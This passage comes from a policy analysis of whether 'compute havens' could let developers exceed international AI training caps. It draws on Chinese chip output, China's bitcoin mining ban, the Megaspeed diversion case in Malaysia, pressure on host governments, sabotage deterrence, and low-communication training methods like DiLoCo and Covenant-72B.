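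The table shows the largest training run that each supply of chips could complete in 90 days if a developer ran all of it in one cluster at 40 per cent of top speed. Each Ascend chip with Chinese memory counts as half an H100.

| Supply of chips | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The two shipments seized in Malaysia in 2026 | 800 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
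| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Huawei's whole output in 2026 | 880,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

Huawei's output in a single year is therefore enough, on paper, to exceed every cap in the draft agreements. Just the chips that use Chinese memory could reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. Suppliers outside China can keep a non-party that makes its own chips far behind the frontier, but they can't stop it from exceeding a cap.

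The arithmetic understates how hard it is to train on these chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei also designed the slower-memory version to run finished models, although a determined developer might find a way to train on it. These problems could delay a violation by some years, but they should shrink as Chinese developers gain experience with the hardware.

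Chinese chips would also make a haven easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 MW of IT power. That is about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW at Google's Omaha site, so a haven equipped by Huawei would need considerably more cooling equipment for the same compute.

China might also supply other havens. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Large exports seem unlikely in the next year or two because, as long as memory is scarce, every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese AI companies, which already can't get enough. That could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, on optimistic assumptions about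 Chinese memory production. If China were then the only seller outside an agreement, it could charge havens a high price, as the last open tax haven can in Elsayyad and Konrad's model.

### Do the specialists have to move too?

People who expect compute havens to be easy to police often argue that only a few specialists can train a frontier model, and that governments could track them. There is little evidence on how many specialists a project needs. DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 failed even though it had chips, money and the chipmaker's own engineers, which suggests that specialists matter. A haven that had to use unfamiliar chips would need more expertise than one with a supply of Nvidia chips.

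But few of these specialists have to be in the haven. A site like Abilene needs thousands of construction workers on site, as well as technicians to replace broken parts, but researchers can work from anywhere with an internet connection. The Chinese engineers who reportedly carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 planned to take their models home afterwards. A government that tried to find havens by tracking where researchers emigrate would have missed them.

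Governments could instead watch who employs the researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten, who classify this as a way of finding hidden data centres, found it in only two of the eight proposals, and Scher is an author of both. If 50 well-known researchers left their jobs in the same year and nobody could say where they had gone, an intelligence agency would have reason to look for a new project. Someone who kept an ordinary job and worked for the haven in the evenings would not attract that attention. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that civil liberties would also limit such monitoring.

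AI agents will probably make the need for skilled staff less of an obstacle. Much of the work in a training run is programming and debugging, and a haven can run agents that do this on the same chips it uses for training. If the agents use a model with public weights, no foreign company could cut off the haven's access. It is uncertain how much this reduces the number of people needed, because the hardest problems in large clusters come from hardware that fails in unexpected ways, and someone with experience may have to solve them. A small run that uses familiar chips and published methods should need the fewest experts. The need for specialists, like the need for buildings, therefore holds back a frontier project much more than one that only has to exceed a strict cap.

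### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In the summer of 2021 China tried to get rid of bitcoin mining by banning it. Like AI computing, mining depends on specialised chips and cheap electricity. Miners run machines that compete to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner receives new bitcoins. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that China had about half of the world's mining power before the ban, although its share was already falling.

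At first the ban looked like a complete success. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place, recorded a Chinese share of zero in July and August. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that by the end of August the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia.

These figures exaggerate how quickly the machines moved. If half of the world's mining disappears from the statistics, a country that had 20 per cent of the total will have 40 per cent without receiving a single machine. Much of the Chinese mining had also continued without appearing in the statistics. The Cambridge data come from mining pools, in which miners combine their efforts and share the rewards, and the pools report where their members appear to connect from.

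In the next set of figures, which ran to January 2022, China's share was back at 21.11 per cent, second only to the United States. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the Cambridge researchers thought such a sudden return unlikely because of the physical constraints. More likely, many miners had never stopped. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* says they seem to have disguised their location until they thought it was safe to reveal it.

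The rest of the lost capacity reappeared elsewhere within months. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* reports that the world's total mining power had reached a new high by early 2022. The figures don't show how much of this power came from machines shipped out of China rather than new ones. More than half of US mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, and the researchers suggest cheap electricity, available buildings and favourable laws as possible reasons. The miners could leave China quickly because other places already had power and space for them.

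Four years after the ban, Bitcoin mining in China was growing again. At the end of October 2025, China had the third largest share of global mining, at 14 per cent, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Miners were using cheap electricity and surplus data centres in some provinces. Sales of mining machines support this figure, and they don't depend on reported locations. The manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to Spirkovski's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Part of the growth may have come because the government lost interest in enforcing the ban, since Beijing has shown signs of softening towards digital assets.

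A powerful government that controlled its own police and electricity companies reduced mining on its territory by perhaps half or two-thirds, and most of the mining it drove out resumed abroad. This is evidence against the view that industries with large electricity bills are easy to police.

Frontier training would be harder to hide or move in this way than bitcoin mining, which divides almost perfectly into small units. A mining machine makes vast numbers of guesses at a value that meets the bitcoin network's requirements, and no guess depends on any other. A pool can give each machine a different range of numbers to try, so a thousand machines in a thousand garages do the same work as a thousand in one warehouse, and they exchange hardly any data. If the police seize one, the pool loses a thousandth of its expected income.

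Ordinary training can't be divided like this, because the copies of a model have to combine their large updates after every step. If a developer scattered the chips among a thousand garages, the chips would sit idle nearly all the time while the updates crossed the internet.

The difference matters less under a strict cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 40 servers with eight H100s each. These fit in one room and draw as much power as a modest bitcoin mine, so nobody has to split up the run to hide it. A 90-day run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP needs 320,000 chips, which would be far harder to scatter than China's bitcoin machines were. The chips' owner would have to find several hundred megawatts in one place before moving them.

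## How much depends on the host government?

Anyone who wants several hundred megawatts in one place needs the host government's permission. That government can also cut the power or send in the police, which outsiders can't do without its consent. Whether a compute haven closes therefore depends largely on what the host would lose by protecting it. In November 2026, Malaysia turned against one suspected company within about a day of an American blacklisting. American officials had been investigating the company since 2024.

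### Megaspeed in Malaysia

Megaspeed is the Singaporean parent of Speedmatrix, the firm that reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026), and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. Crypto News Navigator, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites.

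The allegation is that Megaspeed diverted many of the other 50,000 chips to China. The 50,000 would amount to as many as 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the gap between the two counts doesn't prove diversion, since some of the chips may have been in storage or in transit. Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion as of December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. This is suggestive, because more than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwell chips, but it doesn't establish that the chips in Shanghai were Megaspeed's. As of 1 December there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's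 *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the American investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side.

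Malaysia took little public action against the company until the press covered the story in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether any chips had left the country, and denied that it had cleared anyone. According to Teoh, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there was no sign Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, but he promised to cooperate.

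On 23 November the United States filed a rule adding seven companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need an American licence to obtain American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives the companies and countries as they appear in the rule:

| Country in the US rule | Companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) |
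| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

The Malaysian trade ministry replied that PT Megaspeed International was not a Malaysian company and had no data centre in Malaysia. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The Americans had apparently put one of the seven companies in the wrong country after two years of investigation. Checking the Malaysian company register would have prevented the mistake.

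The legal basis for the listing is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. A committee of government departments can act on such a risk without a conviction or advance notice, and officials will refuse licences by default. Alibaba, which reportedly owns Apex, says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to defend itself. The United States and Singapore are both still investigating Megaspeed, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

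On 24 November Malaysia's investment agency began telling every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. That day DayOne, a large Singapore-based operator, began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts from it, according to sources cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). By 3 December DayOne was moving to terminate the contract.

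### Why Malaysia gave way

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 0.4 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in 2021. In the first nine months of 2026 they accounted for 35.2 per cent, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to Mustaffa. Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of 23.5 gigawatts, about 17 times its present data-centre capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, but only 55 are operating. Without new chips, many of the others will be of little use for AI.

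Banks acted on this dependence before the US government did. By 13 November, three days before the Americans filed their rule on remote access to chips, banking executives said that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One investment banker told Teoh, "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you." The power company that owns YTL's data centres had lost an eighth of its market value that week.

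DayOne's hope of selling shares in the United States gave it another reason to please the Americans. FATCA put the same kind of pressure on banks.

The remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November, also threatened the Malaysian government directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might restrict imports from them, tighten chip licensing or blacklist the firms involved. The rule also required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. It exempted companies with American parents that met reporting requirements, so a Malaysian or Chinese operator had more to lose from the rule than Google did.

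Malaysia's concession was small, however. It advised data centres to drop seven companies, while about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Giving up all of that business would be a much bigger sacrifice, and the Megaspeed case doesn't show that Malaysia would make it in a day. An industry source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built because of the new rules.

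The data centre monitoring law that Malaysia's government is considering would be a smaller concession. It might help the country answer the next American enquiry with its own chip counts.

#### Two years of suspicion

An 18-megawatt site, the size of the one Speedmatrix leased from DayOne, can power about 14,000 H100s. If a compute cap had been in force when American agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the blacklisting, that many chips could have passed 10^25 FLOP within three weeks of the visit and 10^26 within seven months. By the time of the blacklisting, they could have reached about 2.5 × 10^26.

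Most of this delay can't be blamed on Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar said neither the United States nor Singapore had ever formally asked his country for help. Singapore complained that it received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans in its own 2025 investigation. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, citing a senior official's permission. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

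There was also an innocent reason for waiting. Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal until 19 November 2026, so investigators had to show that chips had physically gone to China, and building a criminal case from customs records takes a long time. Under a cap, the remote use itself could have been the violation. Publicity still seems to have mattered, since Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as appearing amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. A host government that gives in within a day helps enforcement only after someone decides to put pressure on it.

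A tenant evicted by its landlord also keeps its servers and the chips in them. American rules require a licence to transfer advanced chips even within Malaysia, and Malaysia has required a permit to send them abroad since 2025. But only Malaysian officials can open a crate in a Malaysian warehouse. Their customs service is sometimes willing to do this. In October it intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers that, according to Fortune, had been labelled as electrical components. An uncooperative host government could have let them through.

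### Hosts with more room to refuse

Malaysia has no frontier chip industry and needs foreign money, so it is about as easy to pressure as a host can be. Other possible hosts differ in what they would lose and in how they could retaliate.

| Kind of host | Example | Where its chips come from | What it could lose | What it could do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer that relies on foreign investors | Malaysia | Mostly Nvidia | New chips, loans, export markets | Turn to Chinese suppliers |
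| Energy exporter with its own capital | United Arab Emirates | Mostly Nvidia | New chips, American protection | Withhold investment, energy or military access |
| Large state with a chip industry | China | Domestic and foreign suppliers | Some of the best chips, foreign markets | Withhold minerals, close its own market |
| Isolated state | North Korea | Smugglers | Very little | Threaten its neighbours |

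The Gulf states can pay for data centres from oil and gas revenue and sovereign wealth funds, so banks can't stop a project there by refusing to lend, as they can in Johor. But the Gulf states still need American chips, and the November rule restored licensing requirements for groups of countries that include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

G42, the largest Emirati AI company, agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. The United States offered a reward as well as a threat, so the case doesn't show how the Emirates would respond to threats alone.

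This leverage is greatest before the chips arrive. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. If it continues to approve chips in batches, each buyer will always have another batch to lose. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in the Emirates may be easier to photograph than a smaller site. Once it is full, though, its owners could do without new chips for a while, and American companies that rely on it would lobby against cutting it off.

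China has much more room to refuse. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List to automatically cover any company at least half owned by a listed one, an obvious way to deal with shell companies. In October China, the main supplier of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), announced broad controls on their export. By the end of the month the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The United States had traded away an enforcement tool that would have worked well against a small country's shell companies.

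Even small hosts may threaten to buy chips from China, but so far this threat has been weak. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Malaysia evidently valued its access to Nvidia's chips more, which was reasonable as long as Huawei had few to export.

The United States is the hardest host to pressure. If it stayed outside a compute cap, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could threaten to withhold lithography machines, chips or memory, but they depend on it for military protection. It also has most of the world's advanced AI clusters. Finance has the same problem, since the United States takes only a limited part in automatic exchange. Outside pressure works best on hosts like Malaysia, which have a small share of the world's compute. Pressure on those hosts would be enough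 if the United States and China both supported the cap, but far from enough if either country was itself the haven.

### When a host says no

Withholding chips, the obvious first response to a host that refuses, would do little to chips that are already running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its models, reports 220 interruptions due to faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of work by about 16,000 H100s. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been about 9 per cent, and a haven with no spare parts would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. A supply cut therefore hurts a host that wants to grow, like Malaysia, much sooner than one that is content to use what it has.

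Governments have a faster remedy in finance. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They could do so because the money was in accounts under their jurisdiction. Nobody can freeze a data centre from abroad in this way unless its chips have a remote off switch. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no such switch and should not have one, because hackers might learn to use it. A government could require one in future chips, but that would not affect chips already in a haven.

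General economic sanctions have a mixed record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts about a third of 204 attempts as at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change of policy. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) accepts only five of the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of that book. Both counts probably make sanctions look weaker than they are, because a government that expects to give in has a reason to do so when sanctions are only threatened. Malaysia's quick response to the American threats is an example. A host that has held out through the threats is therefore likely to be harder to coerce than most.

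Closing a data centre might be a modest change for a host that only wants rent, but it would be a major one for a government that wants the AI model for its own army or intelligence service. Tax havens generally want fees, so other states can in principle compensate them, but it is hard to say what would compensate a government that believes it is about to acquire a decisive weapon.

#### Sabotage and force

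*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers can deter one another from a dangerous bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

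Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that builds an AI far beyond human ability may dominate all the others if it keeps control of it, and will put everyone in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to act before the project succeeds, and they can, because a large data centre is difficult to defend. They could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. A state that foresees this should decide not to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

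The argument mainly concerns great powers, but in some ways it fits a small haven better. A small host could do little to retaliate, so a great power's threat would be more believable. A data centre is also an easier target than a financial haven's assets, which have no single location.

Critics doubt that the attackers would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that the signs rivals can watch, such as chips and data centres, may not reveal an advance in algorithms, so a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI progress is gradual, with no event like a missile launch to trigger retaliation, and that sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work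 without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

A compute cap would answer part of the criticism by giving states a definite line to enforce. But states could most easily justify attacking a huge site that could hardly have any other purpose, and someone could break the strictest caps without such a site.

In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Amazon Web Services said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage disrupted services for ordinary customers, and the company advised them to move work out of the region. The strikes were acts of war against countries that host American companies and forces, not attempts to limit AI, so they are not a test of deterrence. They do show that data centres are vulnerable even in rich, well-defended countries. They also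 suggest two drawbacks of policing by force. An attack harms every tenant in the building, and a user who has a copy of their model can carry on in another country.

The nuclear record is discouraging about the long-term effects of bombing a host's facilities. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air strike in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and determined weapons programme, where before it had only drifted towards one. A host whose large data centre had been bombed might likewise put its next chips in several small buildings. Chips are harder for most states to replace than Iraq's equipment was, so the attack would delay the host for longer if it remained cut off from new chips. If the host could make its own chips, or had a supplier that could, the attackers might have to repeat the strike every few years.

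### The last compute haven

Elsayyad and Konrad's result that each tax haven's closure makes the remaining ones more profitable also applies to compute havens. But the last compute haven can serve only as many customers as it has chips for, whereas a bank in the last tax haven can accept as much money as customers send.

Suppose two havens have 50,000 H100s each and rent them to developers who want to avoid a cap. At $2 an hour, each haven takes in about $880 million a year. Now suppose one haven closes, and the developers go on spending the same total amount on whatever compute they can get. The result depends on what happens to the closed haven's chips:

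| After one haven closes | Chips left in havens | Price per chip-hour | Last haven's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chips go to a monitored site | 50,000 | $4 | $1.75 billion |
| Its chips go to the last haven | 100,000 | $2 | $1.75 billion |

Either way, the last haven earns twice as much as before and has twice as much reason to resist. But in the first case, the closure has halved the compute available to people avoiding the cap. In the second, the amount is unchanged, and the closure has arguably made things worse, since all 100,000 chips may now be in one cluster. Closing a compute haven therefore means taking control of its chips as well as its business. Malaysia's advice to evict Megaspeed's companies dealt only with the business.

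Offering the same terms to all the hosts at once avoids some of the problem, as it does with tax havens. The American rule of November 2026 came close to this by imposing licences on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the same day, so none of them could expect to pick up the business the others lost. Its limit on serving Chinese companies also applies to data centres everywhere.

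The rule still has gaps. C4ADS traced diverted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and India is not one of the five countries, though the government can add others. The rule also does not cover data centres with no American technology. Few of these exist outside China for now, and a developer who moved to one would probably have to pay more for worse chips.

Even the $1.75 billion in the example is small compared with the 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. A country that could host a legal industry of that size would be foolish to give it up for the illicit one. The last haven is therefore more likely to be a country that investors already avoid, or one that wants the models for itself. With 50,000 H100s, such a country could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

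## Can training be spread over many smaller sites?

The power needed to break each cap was calculated for a developer who keeps all the chips in one place. If a training run worked equally well across many small buildings, none of them would have to be large enough to stand out in a satellite image. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the 2024 veto of a Californian AI safety bill, made an early version of this objection, arguing that training across several data centres could start to undermine rules based on compute thresholds.

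Engineers have since trained respectable models over ordinary internet connections. The largest documented such run used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model from 2025. That is far short of what it would take to build the best model in the world, but exceeding a strict cap would take much less.

### Why developers keep their chips together

Copies of a model that train in parallel have to combine their updates after every step, which would take far too long over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the time for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training run needs about 235,000 of them, so it would last some 5,000 years. The dedicated network inside a data centre completes each exchange in seconds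 or less.

Even inside a data centre, one faulty chip can hold up all the others when they work in lockstep. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so some chip fails every 26 seconds. A system that could carry on with fewer chips after a failure still used only 58 per cent of its capacity for useful work. Google, where this research took place, therefore has a good commercial reason to make chips less dependent on one another, whatever happens to compute caps.

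### Training with less communication

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, perhaps for 500 steps, without contacting the others. It then shares how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, use the result to update the shared model, and start again from the updated version.

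Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and moves to 1.04 at one site and 1.02 at another. The average change is 0.03, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 1.03. DiLoCo treats the 0.03 as a direction and adds momentum, so a parameter moves further if it has been moving in the same direction for several rounds. This produces better models than simple averaging.

Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of performance at that setting.

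Later methods also shrink each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That averages 14 bits for every 64 parameters, compared with 2,048 bits at ordinary 32-bit precision, so the update was 146 times smaller. Each site kept a record of the changes it left out and added them to later updates.

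Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets the sites work at different speeds. A central computer collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can often provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

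#### What it costs

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their updates partly conflict. Epoch AI cites tests of DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 64 sites would need 2.25 times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model, and a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Epoch AI calls its sixfold figure naive, since it extrapolates a long way from a few small tests.

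Google's results suggest that the newer method wastes less compute. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) using eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. A smaller model in the same paper, trained with about a twentieth of the compute, scored about 60. If scores rise steadily between those two levels of compute, losing a third of the compute would lower the score by more than one point, and a gap of 0.3 corresponds to losing roughly 10 per cent. Differences this small could easily be noise, and eight groups are not very many.

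Sites also sit idle while they exchange updates, but good compression has nearly solved this problem. Exchanges took up about 18 per cent of the training time for INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024. In the Covenant run, each site calculated for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so it was idle for less than 6 per cent of the time.

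A compute cap would count every operation, including those wasted by spreading a run over many sites. A developer who trained this way and stopped at the cap would therefore have a worse model than a rival who did the same number of operations in one cluster, and could catch up only by exceeding the cap.

Low-communication training also requires each site to be large enough to hold a complete copy of the model. Participants in the Covenant run each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Even eight of the older H100 chips cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, which rules out people with only an ordinary home computer.

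Some researchers are trying to remove this requirement by splitting up the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides a model into blocks that separate machines can train without waiting for one another. In simulations of an internet-wide network, the trained model was as good as one from perfectly synchronised machines when 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, but quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent did. The models were tiny by current standards, so it is too early to say whether the approach will work for models large enough to be useful.

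### A few large sites or many small ones

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy debates often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant pools of compute. OpenAI and Google used this approach for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, though neither has revealed how far apart the data centres were. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the compute and no central organisation is in charge.

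This definition is based on who controls the chips. The distinction also matters for finding training runs, because distributed runs have mostly used a few large data centres, while decentralised runs have used many small sites.

Large linked data centres remain visible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how an American company could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among 23 sites near existing power plants. Each site would have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare power. The company would lay 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre so that the sites could exchange updates every few seconds, which would make low-communication training unnecessary. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

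Dividing a frontier run among the 23 sites would solve a problem with the electricity supply but do very little to hide the run. The smallest site would draw thirty times the 10-megawatt detection floor. The company would also need permits to bury cable across several states, and everyone involved would know whose project it was.

Companies don't seem to be giving up on single campuses either. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a worry that governments will lose track of who owns which chips if the industry abandons its huge sites. So far those sites are still growing, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest campuses they can get power for and link them only when they need more capacity, since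 a single campus is simpler to run.

Distributed training could matter more for places with many medium-sized clusters. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Europe's chips are in clusters that are each too small for frontier training. If all the clusters could be combined without any loss, they could complete a run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

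The same would be true of several small compute havens. A limit on the size of each cluster would then restrict them less than it seems to, and closing one haven would not necessarily stop a run that used them all. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also think pooling makes cooperation between European governments easier, because more of them get a share of the infrastructure. But a group of havens would have to trust each other with a valuable model, and other states would have more governments to pressure.

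Decentralised training is a more serious challenge. Kryś and colleagues warn that if a network had no central point, authorities would have nobody to order to stop. They add that no training project had achieved this by 2025. The Covenant run came closer than most, since anyone with suitable chips could join, but it still relied on a validator to decide which updates to accept. Participants exchanged those updates through a storage service run by one American company, Cloudflare.

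### The largest dispersed runs

Covenant-72B is the largest model known to have been trained over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the total was about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The project paid participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model, which discouraged people from submitting useless or copied work. It accepted updates from an average of about 17 participants per round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

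Lidin and colleagues compare the result with other models trained over the internet and with two trained on conventional clusters. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. The compute figures use the same six-operations rule.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
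| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | Conventional cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Conventional cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than the two conventional models on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of a text. Overall it is about as good as they are, and far better than the earlier dispersed models.

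The comparison slightly favors dispersed training. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data. Some of Covenant's success may come from better data, which would hide part of the performance lost by training over the internet. Measuring that loss would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, which nobody has done at 72 billion parameters.

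Google's published experiments are better controlled but smaller. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant's total.

All of these are far below the frontier. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, about a thousand times as much as the Covenant run. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times bigger. Even non-profit projects now use more compute than Covenant did. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the non-profit Marin project began training a model on donated chips in 2026. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was due to learn from 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant's total.

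#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites than the rest of training. The machines that generate the model's practice answers have to download new versions of the model from time to time, but they send back only text. They can also use a version that is a few training steps out of date.

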